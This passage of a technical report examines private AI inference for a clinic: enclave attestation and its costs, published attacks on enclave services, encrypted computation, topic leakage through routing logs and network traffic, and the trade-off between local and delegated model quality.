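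4. **Inference.** The enclave decrypts the request, runs the model and encrypts the answer before it leaves.

The key exchange and the attestation must come from the same machine. Otherwise the provider could exchange keys from an ordinary server and pass on a genuine attestation report from an enclave on another machine.

The device must also refuse to send anything if a check fails, as does the journal app described in *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026). The app checks signed evidence from the processor and graphics chip before it sends even a password, and it ties the encrypted session to the machine. If any check fails, it doesn't fall back to another service. The accepted values are in the app's public source code, so the company can't change them without releasing a new version that everyone can see. The service runs only the small model that newer computers can run locally,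 but the same checks would work for a stronger one.

Users of an enclave still have to trust the chip makers and all the software inside the enclave. The Stanford demonstration ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which used closed-source code that outsiders could not inspect, so its users still had to trust Microsoft. Biderman and colleagues call their code an unaudited research prototype.

### What an enclave costs

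Attestation in the Stanford protocol took 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat. After that, most of the slowdown came from encrypting the instructions and data that pass between the main processor and the graphics chip. The graphics chip runs at normal speed, so the slowdown is smaller when the chip does more work for each instruction.

Two later studies measured newer set-ups. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) used the same graphics chip as the Stanford group but a different processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used Nvidia's newer B200. The table shows the drop in requests or tokens handled in a given time.

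| Graphics chip and workload | Loss of speed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| H100, model with 3 billion parameters | 22% | Biderman and colleagues |
| H100, model with 32 billion parameters | 0.3% | Biderman and colleagues |
| H100, Mistral-7B | 17.7% | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference* |
| H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21.1% | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference* |
| B200, well configured | 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
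| B200, standard settings | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |

Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, which may be why it lost as much speed as the smallest model. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low figures, but they also published the poor results with standard settings. A clinic that writes a few letters a day would find even a 40% loss of speed acceptable.

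### Who offers enclaves

The clinic's main obstacle is that few of the strongest models are available this way. OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), requests and answers stay encrypted except inside isolated hardware that OpenAI can't look into. The Chinese news report *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026) describes the product as an early test version without a published price. OpenAI pairs Private Inference with automated safety checks meant to work without showing the content to staff.

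The same report describes a different arrangement, in which Anthropic stores a business customer's data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys. This gives the customer control over stored data but doesn't by itself secure the machine that runs the model.

The Canadian company Cohere added enclaves to Model Vault, its service for businesses, in September 2026. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish the software that serves its models so that auditors can check whether it logs or leaks data. Until a provider publishes this software, a matching hash proves only that the machine runs the software the provider chose, not that the software keeps data private.

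Smaller services such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already sell enclave-based access to models as their distinguishing feature.

### Attacks on the chips and the software

The provider, or the data centre it rents from, has physical access to the servers and can use it to attack the chips. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to watch the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted keys that sign attestation reports, which would let an attacker pass off an unsealed machine as a sealed one.

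Software is an easier target than hardware. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes three failures that became public in November 2026, none of which involved breaking a chip.

The first came to light when the security researcher HD Moore sent AI providers prompts containing fake secrets and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many providers, then disconnected three companies, apparently including Phala. The breached Phala server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attack also relied on breaking in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the enclave.

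An attacker ran malicious code at NEAR AI between 6 and 8 November. The model-serving software had a control function that could turn incoming data into running code, and NEAR AI had not set a password for it. A flaw in another NEAR AI program let the attacker reach that function from outside. Attestation gave no protection because the flaws were in the approved software. An outside company, teemoon, had reviewed that software and noticed the missing password in August, but it did not find either of the steps that the attacker used.

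Venice's flaw left the model's answers open to interception. The user's device sends a key for encrypting the answer, but this key travels outside the encrypted part of the request and passes through Venice's own server. An insider or intruder at Venice could replace it with another key and read the answer. Four volunteer reviews since March had missed the problem, including one of Miller's own. Miller knows of only one professional audit that covers any of this software, a 2025 review of a component that all three services depend on.

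These cases show how much an enclave's security depends on details that a clinic can't check alone. But each one required a mistake or an intrusion, whereas a provider that keeps the unprotected activations it receives needs only a copy of the local layers to recover the text.

### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption removes the need for a sealed machine, because the server works on the data without decrypting it. Only the user's device has the key, so even a malicious provider can't read the request. Secure multiparty computation splits the data into random-looking shares and gives them to several computers, which compute the result together. No computer can recover the text unless enough of them combine their shares.

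Cunningham compares how much each approach slows a model down:

| Approach | Estimated slowdown | What the user relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Split inference | 3–5 times | The provider can't reverse the activations |
| Enclave | 2–3 times | The chips and the software inside are secure |
| Multiparty computation | 8–50 times | The computers don't pool their shares |
| Homomorphic encryption | 100–1,000 times | The encryption is sound and the key stays on the device |

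These are rough estimates from other work, and the enclave figure is clearly too high for well-configured current hardware. If the homomorphic figure is right, a 500-token letter that Mistral 7B writes in 13 seconds on a local graphics card would take between 21 minutes and three and a half hours with homomorphic encryption.

The estimate for multiparty computation may be too favourable for large models. *Cachemir* (2026), a paper on a homomorphic encryption system, cites PUMA, an earlier multiparty system that needed about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, the same letter would take more than 41 hours.

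Progress is quick, but it started from a low base. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation…* (September 2026), Fan, Chen and colleagues ran an encrypted 128-token input through all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B on a single H100. That length is enough for the clinic's short request but not for a patient's file. *TurboFHE* (November 2026) spreads such calculations over several graphics chips.

A clinic can already run an 8-billion-parameter model on its own computer, so it gains nothing by encrypting requests to one. The much larger models that would improve the letter would need far more encrypted calculation. For now, homomorphic encryption suits smaller jobs, such as the record search in Bae and colleagues' system.

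## What the choice of model reveals

Encrypting a request or keeping it on the clinic's own machine hides its text, but not necessarily which model answered it. If a gate keeps sensitive requests local, anyone who reads a log entry marked "local" can infer that the request was probably sensitive.

Suppose an IT administrator can see an employee's log but not the text of the requests. Ten percent of the employee's requests are medical, and the gate keeps 90% of those and 20% of the others local. Out of 100 requests, 9 medical ones and 18 others stay local. An entry marked "local" therefore raises the probability that the request was medical from 10% to 9 ÷ 27, or 33%. An entry marked "remote" lowers it to 1 ÷ 73, or about 1%.

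A more accurate gate reveals more about which requests are sensitive. If it kept 99% of the medical requests and only 2% of the others local, 85% of the local entries would be medical. False alarms send harmless requests to the weaker model, but they also make the sensitive requests somewhat harder to identify.

Over many entries, the number of local ones can indicate what a person tends to ask about. With the first gate, an employee who never asks about medicine would have about 4 local entries in 20, and one who asks about it half the time would have about 11.

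### Who can see the route

Chen (2026) surveyed eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*. At least six can store the model, time and caller of each request without storing its content: OpenRouter, LiteLLM, Kong, Cloudflare, Helicone and AWS. OpenRouter and LiteLLM do this by default. Every member of an OpenRouter organisation can see the model, cost and timing of all other members' requests.

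Turning off content logging doesn't remove these records, and some last longer than the text would. By default, LiteLLM never deletes its usage records. An employer could use them to guess which employees often ask about their health, and an intruder or a court could obtain them years later. A clinic that keeps a record of what leaves each device, so that it can find leaks, creates the same kind of evidence.

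### Gaps between sensitive and ordinary requests

Chen also measured how much such records reveal, using 1.7 million real chatbot requests from two public collections. Two of the three routers studied, RouteLLM and notdiamond-0001, are designed to save money. Each estimates whether a strong model would answer a request better than a cheap one, and uses the strong model if the estimate is high enough. The third, a domain router from the vLLM Semantic Router project, sorts requests by subject. None routes by sensitivity, so anything their choices reveal is a side effect.

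For the two cost-saving routers, Chen set the threshold so that half of ordinary requests went to the strong model. Logs often include a request's length, which can itself hint at the topic, so the study compared sensitive requests with ordinary ones of similar length:

gap = share of sensitive requests sent to the strong model − share of ordinary requests of similar length sent there

The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A negative gap means that sensitive requests went to the strong model less often.

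| Topic | RouteLLM, all requests | RouteLLM, repeated prompts removed | notdiamond-0001, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | −32 | −19 | −28 |
| Self-harm | −24 | −19 | −10 |
| Medical | −33 | −31 | −15 |
| Sexual | +10 | Not given | −5 |
| Violence | +7 | Not given | −5 |

The harassment and self-harm results for RouteLLM are the best supported. Chen pre-registered them, writing down the test and the passing mark (a gap of at least 10 points) before downloading the data, and both passed. However, 61% of the harassment requests in the new data repeated prompts Chen had already explored. The gaps still passed without those repeats, but Chen added that check after seeing the results.

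The medical figures are exploratory. Chen had pre-registered that test too, but it relied on a language model to pick out the medical requests, and only 70% of its picks matched the reference labels, below the 85% Chen had required. An AI assistant had produced the reference labels. The results for sexual and violent requests were secondary.

The direction of the gap depends on the router. RouteLLM sent more sexual requests to the strong model, while notdiamond-0001 sent fewer, so an observer has to learn how each router assigns requests before they can infer much from its log. An administrator could probably learn this from requests whose content they already know, such as their own.

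The strong model's advantage explains only a small part of the gaps. Chen ran both routers on RouterBench, a set of 36,497 test prompts with each model's answers marked as correct or incorrect. The routers sent questions on medicine, psychology, human sexuality and law to the strong model 13 to 42 points less often than other prompts. An ideal router, which used the strong model wherever it did better, had gaps of only 1 to 11 points.

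### What twenty decisions say about a person

Chen then tested whether an attacker could tell from routing records which users often ask medical questions. The test compared users whose requests were at least 20% medical with users who made no medical requests. The attacker saw only how many of each user's first 20 requests RouteLLM had sent to the strong model.

The usual measure for such a test is AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that the attacker's score ranks a randomly chosen frequent medical asker above a randomly chosen person from the other group, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attacker scores 1.

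The attacker scored 0.71 with RouteLLM and 0.66 with notdiamond-0001, while message length alone gave 0.54. The test failed because the RouteLLM score fell short of the pre-registered target of 0.75, and the score is exploratory in any case because the medical labels are doubtful. Only about 1 in 17 test users frequently asked medical questions, so most of the people an employer flagged on this evidence would probably be false alarms.

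With the domain router, the record shows whether the software labelled each request "health", and the AUC was 0.92. Chen calls this an upper estimate because the router's labels also helped choose which messages the language model checked. A sensitivity gate is more like this router than the other two because it also routes requests by what they are about.

Hiding the individual log entries would help little, because the 0.71 came from a simple count that a monthly bill might show. In a related test, the itemised log added only about 0.02.

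### Equal rates and fixed routes

Chen tested several ways of changing RouteLLM's choices to hide the topic. The last column of the table shows how much of the router's benefit over random choice remains, according to the router's own estimates. Those estimates are a poor guide to real quality, because RouteLLM did slightly worse than random choice on RouterBench.

| Defence | Medical gap (points) | AUC from the count of 20 requests | Estimated benefit kept |
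|---|---|---|---|
| None | −33 | 0.72 | 100% |
| Equal rates, perfect labels | 0 | 0.60 | 99% |
| Equal rates, cheap classifier | −15 | 0.65 | 99% |
| One model per conversation | −32 | 0.69 | 81% |
| One model per user | −20 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Half of each user's requests to each model | −5 | 0.50 | 23% |

The first defence sends the same share of medical, legal and other requests to the strong model within each band of message lengths, choosing those with the highest scores in each group. On RouterBench this lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points and made the answers 2% to 4% cheaper. The defence needs accurate topic labels and a separate group for each topic. When Chen pooled the four sensitive subjects into one group, RouteLLM's medical gap went from −24 to +14 points.

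Equal rates work for a router that saves money, because either model may receive any request, but they don't work for a privacy gate. In the first example, 27% of all requests stay local, so equal rates would send 73% of the medical requests to the provider. Equalising the rates without sending out anything sensitive would require keeping every request local.

Using one model for a whole conversation barely helped, since the first message still determines the route. With a privacy gate, a conversation that starts with a harmless question and turns to an illness would also have to switch to the trusted model partway through, and the log would show when. Assigning each person one model works better with a gate. If everyone who handles patient files always uses the trusted model, the log shows only who has that job, but those people can't use the stronger model even for harmless work.

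Under the rule in the last row, the router chooses freely for the first request in each pair, and the second request goes to the other model. The row looks perfect because the count is always 10 out of 20, but an observer who reads only the first entry of each pair sees the router's original choices. Chen later added this attack, which reached an AUC of 0.73.

### Noise in the record

Another approach is to make the record of routing decisions unreliable. Gaikwad (2025) proves in *AVEC* that a gate with fixed rules can't give differential privacy if anyone can see its decision. If changing one name in a request switches the route from remote to local, the two versions always produce different records, which rules out differential privacy for any finite ε.

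AVEC therefore adds noise to the decision before releasing it. The record is correct with probability

e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1)

and shows the opposite route the rest of the time. An observer who tries to guess the true route then has an advantage of at most tanh(ε/2), where 0 means that the record doesn't help and 1 means that it gives the route away. At ε = 1, the record is correct 73% of the time and the advantage is at most 0.46. In the first example, an entry marked "local" would then raise the probability of a medical request from 10% to 17% instead of 33%.

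Gaikwad tested the design only in simulation, without real language models. The noise protects only a record that the owner controls, because the provider knows which requests it received and someone watching the network can see whether a call went out.

To mislead those observers, the gate would have to randomise the route itself. With the same rule at ε = 1, it would send 27% of the sensitive requests to the provider. AVEC also alters names and other details in whatever it sends, but a clinic that keeps a request local has already judged it too risky to send. The gate can therefore randomise the route only for harmless requests.

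### Noise in one direction

Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues (2017), in *One-sided Differential Privacy*, studied this kind of restriction for databases. In their example, a building's software can report where people are unless they are in the smokers' lounge. If it gives no answer about Bob, he must be in the lounge. They call this an exclusion attack. A log entry marked "local" similarly reveals that the task involved sensitive data.

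Their remedy is to withhold some harmless records as well. *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy* (2021) states the rule for a single record, and a gate could apply it to requests. A sensitive request always stays local, and a harmless one goes out with probability 1 − e^(−ε). Seeing "local" can then multiply the odds that a request was sensitive by at most e^ε. If 10% of requests are sensitive and the gate recognises all of them, the rule gives these results:

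| ε | Harmless requests kept local | Chance that a "local" request is sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 15% |
| 1 | 37% | 23% |
| 2 | 14% | 45% |
| 3 | 5% | 69% |

Sending harmless tasks to the weaker model helps hide which tasks are sensitive. But to keep the chance that a task sent there is sensitive near its starting value of 10%, the weaker model would have to do nearly all the harmless work, leaving little for the stronger model.

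Whatever the setting, a remote entry means that the gate classified the request as harmless, because it never deliberately sends out a sensitive one. Doudalis and colleagues accept this because their definition protects only sensitive records, but it can still matter in an office. If a manager wants to know who asked the AI about reporting misconduct on Tuesday, the manager can nearly rule out everyone whose requests that day all went to the remote model, and suspect the few people who remain.

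The guarantee also weakens when requests are related. The proof assumes that the observer knows of no connection between records, but messages in a conversation usually share a topic. Suppose 10% of conversations are entirely medical. At ε = 1, one local entry raises the probability that a conversation is medical to 23%, and three in a row raise it to 69% if the gate makes a new random choice each time. Choosing once per conversation avoids this, at least until a harmless conversation turns sensitive.

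### What a network observer learns

An internet provider or office network operator can see when a computer contacts an AI service. A request handled by a trusted model on the same computer creates no such traffic, so the observer may not know about it, although a pause in a series of calls could be a hint. If the trusted model runs on a shared server, the office network operator can see a connection to that server instead.

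When a request does go out, encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the data. Most services stream an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Each encrypted piece is as long as the original text plus a constant, so the sequence of sizes reflects the lengths of the words. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) reports an early test on ChatGPT in which medical questions could be distinguished from coding questions with over 80% probability after one message.

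In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise questions about the legality of money laundering among 11,716 unrelated questions. They tested 28 commercial models and projected that, for 17 of them, an observer could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic. Their test was too small to support that projection. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 10,000, only 5% to 17% of its alarms would be correct.

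OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced defences before the paper was published. One defence adds random text to each piece of the answer to disguise its length. On one model, this lowered the classifier's score, which combines precision and recall, from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think this probably removes the practical risk from current attacks, but the timing still leaks information.

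In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues used encrypted traffic alone to identify which of ten models had answered a request. They were right 97.7% of the time, and 92% of the time with twenty models. Someone on the network could therefore learn which of two cloud models a router had chosen without seeing any log. Using only the traffic of the answer, the researchers also identified which of six types of request, such as coding or summarising, had been made. They were right 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing, though the paper's abstract gives 77%.

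These tests ran small models on the researchers' own server with only 60 different prompts, and the attacker knew all the possible answers in advance. Accuracy would probably be lower against a large commercial service, where people ask about anything. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved AI agents, adds that an observer must be on the network path and needs a separately trained classifier for each provider.

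A clinic can reduce this leak by asking for the whole letter at once instead of receiving it piece by piece. The observer then sees little more than the answer's total size and how long it took. In tests by Pouryousef and colleagues, the total size identified the type of request only 37% of the time.

Keeping the model local doesn't hide a request if the model searches the web. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied research agents that can run on the user's own computer. For each question, an agent visited 70 to 140 websites in a short time. An observer who saw only which sites it contacted, and when, could reconstruct a prompt that captured over 73% of the original's purpose and subject matter. Mixing in decoy questions or limiting the agent to general-purpose sites made the attack 29% less effective on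 average. If the clinic's trusted model looked up ustekinumab, Crohn's disease and the insurer's appeal rules on specialist websites, the internet provider could guess what the letter was about, even though no AI company had received it.

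## What is lost in quality and when delegation is worth it

Whatever leaks through the request, the route or the network traffic has to be weighed against the better answer that the stronger model provides. Delegating a request is worthwhile if

V × (Q₁ − Q₀) > D × H + C

Here Q₁ is the chance of an acceptable answer with delegation, and Q₀ is the chance when the trusted model works alone. V is how much more an acceptable answer is worth than an unacceptable one. D is the number of private items disclosed, H is the expected harm from each, and C is the cost of any extra delay and computing.

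### The rule applied to PAPILLON

PAPILLON raised the share of acceptable answers from 81.5% to 85.5% but disclosed 7.5% of the private items in the requests. Each request had about three private items, so 100 requests would yield 4 more acceptable answers and disclose 22 or 23 items, or between five and six for each extra acceptable answer.

Suppose an acceptable answer saves the clinic $50 of work. The four extra answers are worth $200, so delegation is worthwhile if the expected harm is below about $9 per item, leaving aside delay and computing costs. If each disclosed item has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $20,000 of harm, the expected harm is $2 and delegation is worthwhile, but at 1 in 1,000 the expected harm is $20 and it isn't. Few clinics could say which chance is closer to the truth. The clinic saves the time while the patient bears most of the harm, so H should reflect the harm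 a leak would do to the patient.

Sending everything to GPT-4o-mini gave 6.7 more acceptable answers per 100 than the local model, but disclosed all 300 or so items. Going from PAPILLON to full disclosure therefore adds 2.7 acceptable answers per 100 and discloses about 100 more items for each one. That is not worthwhile unless the items are nearly harmless.

These figures are approximate. The 7.5% is an average of each request's own leakage, so the total would be higher if long documents with many items leaked more than short emails. The rule also treats harm as a sum, although exposing a name and a diagnosis together does more damage than exposing them separately. The gain is uncertain too. With 237 test queries, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way if the two scores were independent. Both systems answered the same queries, so the real margin is probably smaller, but the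 true gain could still be close to zero.

Part of the gain may come from the pipeline itself rather than from a stronger model. Siyan and colleagues found that PAPILLON beat the local-only baseline by 2.3 points even with GPT-3.5-turbo, which did worse than the local model when each worked alone. The pipeline may have helped by giving the local model better instructions and a draft to improve. A fairer baseline would let the local model write and revise its own draft.

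Both models in the main experiment also date from 2024. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which can run on a well-equipped laptop, scores 145 on the capability index, while GPT-4o, the larger version of GPT-4o-mini, scores 129. Many users could now get better answers from a local model than PAPILLON got from its remote one. The benefit of delegation depends on the gap between the two models, so the 4-point gain is little evidence of what delegation would add with today's models.

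The average is also based on PAPILLON delegating every request, though the local model handled 81.5% of them acceptably. If PAPILLON could delegate only the other 18.5%, with the same leakage per request, it would disclose about 4 items per 100 requests and gain at least as many acceptable answers as it does by delegating everything. No trusted model can identify its own failures perfectly, but even a rough ability to do so would improve the trade-off between privacy and quality.

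### How far local models trail

The size of the gap depends on the owner's hardware. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently of their developers, combines its results in an Intelligence Index. Its April 2026 article *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* compares small open models with large ones and with the best remote models. In August, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reported newer scores for open models. Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) published its highest score for a remote model.

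| Index and date | Runs on a laptop | Open model that needs a server | Best remote model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, April 2026 | 42 (Qwen3.5 27B) | 51 (GLM-5.1) | 57 (Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 145 (Qwen3.5 35B-A3B) | 152 (Kimi K2.6) | 159 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Artificial Analysis, August and September 2026 | 52 (Qwen 3.8 27B) | 53 (GLM-5.2) | 66 (Claude Fable 5.1) |

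Scores are comparable only within a row, because the two companies use different scales and Artificial Analysis changes its tests. The last row may understate what a server can do, since newer open models were already available. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged two of these models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that customers had been paying Anthropic for.

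More recent scores use another scale, the Progress Index. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, a German-language comparison of small open models, ranked Qwen4 35B A3B and Inkling 2 Mini first with 300 points each. Gemma 4 31B, released in April, scored 253. The company's Chinese-language comparison of large models, *大型开放权重 AI 模型比较(>150B)*, gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 341 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 324. The best small models gained 47 points in eight months, and at that pace they would reach Kimi's current score in about seven more months. Differences of a few points mean little, since Nanbeige4.3-33B scored 306 in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, and 299 in December.

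Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Intelligence Index in August. Inkling 2 Mini, which has a similar Progress Index score, scored only 20 in November, evidently because Artificial Analysis had made the Intelligence Index much harder. Laptop models are therefore probably further behind on difficult work than the 14 points in the table suggest.

A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in quality when the strongest models improve quickly. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a remote model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51, but the best remote model at the time scored 60. Qwen 3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 in August, so it trailed GPT-5.4, released in March, by a little over five months. That is somewhat less than Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 6 to 12 months for models that run on a single gaming card. For the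 best open models of any size, however, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

Models with the same overall score can also differ widely on particular tasks. In April, Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.5 27B the same overall score as GPT-5 at its medium setting. The small model scored higher on agent tasks (55 against 46) but much lower on a test of whether models know facts and avoid inventing answers (−42 against −10). More reasoning did not close that gap, because small models store fewer facts. In the clinic's letter, a small model might therefore organise the argument well but invent a clinical trial to support it.

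### Easy tasks and long tasks

Delegation improves quality least on everyday requests. On the general requests in DelegateCI-Bench, delegating to GPT-4o through the trained rewriter raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by only 7.1 points. *Need to Know* reports a gain of 17.7 points, from 71.8% to 89.5%, for the much weaker Qwen 2.5 1.5B. As local models improve, delegation adds less on requests like these.

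In *Running local models is good now*, Boykis (2026) describes using Gemma 4 on a 2022 Mac to proofread blog posts, write software tests and split a program into modules. Boykis estimated that local coding agents have about 75% of the accuracy and speed of the strongest models. This is a personal impression, but it suggests that many private coding tasks no longer need a provider.

Small differences in reliability compound on long tasks. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and no errors are corrected, a task with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. Over 50 steps, a model that gets 99% of steps right completes the task 61% of the time, while one that gets 97% right completes it 22% of the time.

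Real agents can notice and fix mistakes, but small models may not do so reliably. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes using local Qwen models in a small software business. The models did useful work, but Ellis couldn't trust them unsupervised because they got stuck in endless loops and invented things. Both problems were worst when Ellis compressed a model to fit an ordinary graphics card.

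Long tasks gain more from delegation, but they can also expose more data. An agent that consults the provider at every step may send 50 payloads instead of one. The best candidates for delegation are therefore long tasks in which the provider can help without seeing the data, such as by writing the plan, as in PlanTwin.

### When private requests are also hard

If the most private requests are also the most difficult, a rule that keeps them local gives the weaker model the work it does worst. Perplexity's Jon Staff told Nuñez that confidential work is often the most important to get right. That is a vendor's argument for its product, and important work isn't always difficult. A letter that gives a patient a diagnosis is important, but a small model may write it well.

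Benchmarks give a rough estimate of how often a private request needs a stronger model. On PUPA, where every query contains private details, GPT-4o-mini gave 6.7 more acceptable answers per 100 than Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4-turbo gave 9.5 more. On DelegateCI-Bench's medical questions, GPT-4o answered 18.8 more per 100 correctly than Llama 3.1 8B and 32.2 more than Qwen 2.5 7B. Because these are exam questions, they show that a stronger model can help a lot with medicine, but they don't show how often a real patient's request is that hard.

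Chen's test on RouterBench gives some evidence against a strong link between how sensitive a prompt is and whether it needs the strong model. An ideal router would have sent questions on medicine, psychology, human sexuality and law to the strong model slightly less often than other prompts. But these were standard test questions, which are easier to sort by subject than by how private a real user would consider them.

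Counting private requests doesn't answer the question either. *Need to Know* cites an earlier study that examined 11,305 filtered conversations and found 2,849 queries with sensitive details that the task didn't need. Removing those details should have little effect on answer quality, however hard the question is. The difficult cases are those where the answer depends on the private facts. A benchmark could measure how common these cases are by recording, for each real request, whether the private facts were necessary and whether the local model failed.

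An organisation can also test models on its own work. Legal and medical tasks are worth testing separately because small models' factual errors matter more there. Artificial Analysis now evaluates models on legal agent work and medical reasoning over long documents, and these results should be more useful to a law firm or clinic than an overall index.

Some requests involve private data, but their hard part can be answered without it. The clinic could ask the provider which published trials support ustekinumab after infliximab has failed, without mentioning a patient. The trusted model could then apply the answer to the patient's file. This doesn't help if the file is the difficult part, for example when hundreds of pages of notes contradict each other about which drugs the patient took. The clinic would then need a stronger model on its own server, an enclave or a person to read the notes.

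### Where quality is lost

A delegated answer can be worse than the remote model's answer to the full request, either because the prompt lost information or because the trusted model used the reply badly. The medical results in *Need to Know* help separate these two causes.

Presidio's results show the effect of removal alone, because GPT-4o's answer to the redacted question was the final answer. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 64.2%, although 95.3% of the essential facts remained by the benchmark's count. The few missing facts may have been the most important ones. Presidio replaces dates and times with placeholders, and it may also have hidden a patient's age or how long a symptom had lasted.

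With the trained rewriter, accuracy depended heavily on how the trusted model used the remote model's reply. The researchers tested the same rewriter and remote model, GPT-4o, with three local models. Final accuracy was 41.2% with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 62.0% with Qwen 2.5 7B and 66.7% with Llama 3.1 8B. All three would have scored about the same if they had simply copied GPT-4o's answers. The smallest model probably rejected or misread many correct answers. Using Presidio with no local model would have been 23 points more accurate than using that model.

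For a multiple-choice question, the system can skip the merging step and return the remote answer. The clinic's letter is harder, because the trusted model has to add details to the draft without changing its argument. Software that only fills in placeholders leaves the argument intact but can't add anything about the bus route, while an enclave avoids both kinds of loss.

Running a model locally also adds delay. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that an Apple M4 Max laptop produces 8 to 12 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token. The limit is how fast the laptop can read the model from memory, so a 27-billion-parameter model of the same type should produce about 20 to 30. At that speed, a 500-token letter would take around 20 seconds. It would take much longer if the model reasoned before answering. In Artificial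 Analysis' tests, Qwen3.5 27B produced about four times as many tokens with reasoning as without, and scored 5 points higher. PAPILLON adds further delay because it runs the local model twice for each request.

Spending more on hardware raises the local-only baseline without disclosing any data. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 14 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 552 billion parameters, needs about 276 gigabytes, or at least four H100 chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion, needs about 1,400 gigabytes, or at least 18 H100s. Few clinics would buy 18 H100s to improve their letters, but a hospital group might share a smaller server. Ellis reports that a single professional graphics card paid for itself in two or three months. Local work can also save usage fees. Perplexity charges for the cloud model that plans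 and assigns the work, but not for tokens produced on the user's Mac.

### Whether users know which model answered

A user who expects the stronger model may not notice that the weaker one answered. The loss in quality can also be hard to see in an average. Suppose 10% of requests are private and stay with the local model, which answers 80% of them acceptably. The provider's model answers 95% of the rest acceptably. Overall, 93.5% of answers are acceptable, only 1.5 percentage points below the provider's rate, but private requests fail four times as often as the others.

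Perplexity lets its users choose where to run the parts of a task that its gate flags. To choose sensibly, they need to know how much worse the local answer is likely to be.

Anthropic's safety filters have created a similar problem for people who test models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in its index because the filters had flagged them. Evaluators had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring the mixture that customers would get. With Fable 5.1, weaker models produced about 4% of the output, according to Artificial Analysis. A system that routes by sensitivity also needs a score for the mixture, and a separate score for private requests because it sends those to the weaker model.

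With PAPILLON, a notice that names only one model would be misleading, because the trusted model writes the final answer even when it has queried the provider's model. A more useful notice would show which model wrote the text, whether the provider's model was used, and what information the provider received. The software can display this on the user's screen without adding it to a shared log, where it could reveal which requests were sensitive. An administrator who sees that a small local model wrote the appeal letter alone can check the letter's medical claims before sending it to the insurer.

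## When the system looks safer than it is

A notice on the administrator's screen can show what the provider received, but not what the provider could infer from it. To estimate that, developers usually attack their own system. This can reveal a leak but can't rule one out, because a better attack might succeed where theirs failed.

PlanTwin kept every listed secret from its planner on 60 tasks, but that is too few to confidently rule out a leak in one task out of 20. If each task had a 5% chance of leaking a secret, all 60 would still be clean about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰).

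### Five verdicts on a privacy test

*Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) sorts privacy claims into five verdicts. The examples in the table apply these verdicts to the clinic's rewritten request.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | A working attack recovered more than the agreed limit | The attacker recovers Ruth Palmer's job |
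| Non-detection | A working attack stayed within the limit | The attacker fails to recover the job |
| Undetermined | The test had gaps, or nobody showed that the attack worked | The attacker fails, but might also have failed on the original request |
| Invalid | A fault made the test measure something else | The software compares the attacker's guesses with another patient's file |
| Out of scope | The claim goes beyond the conditions tested | The test covers one request, but the provider keeps a year of them |

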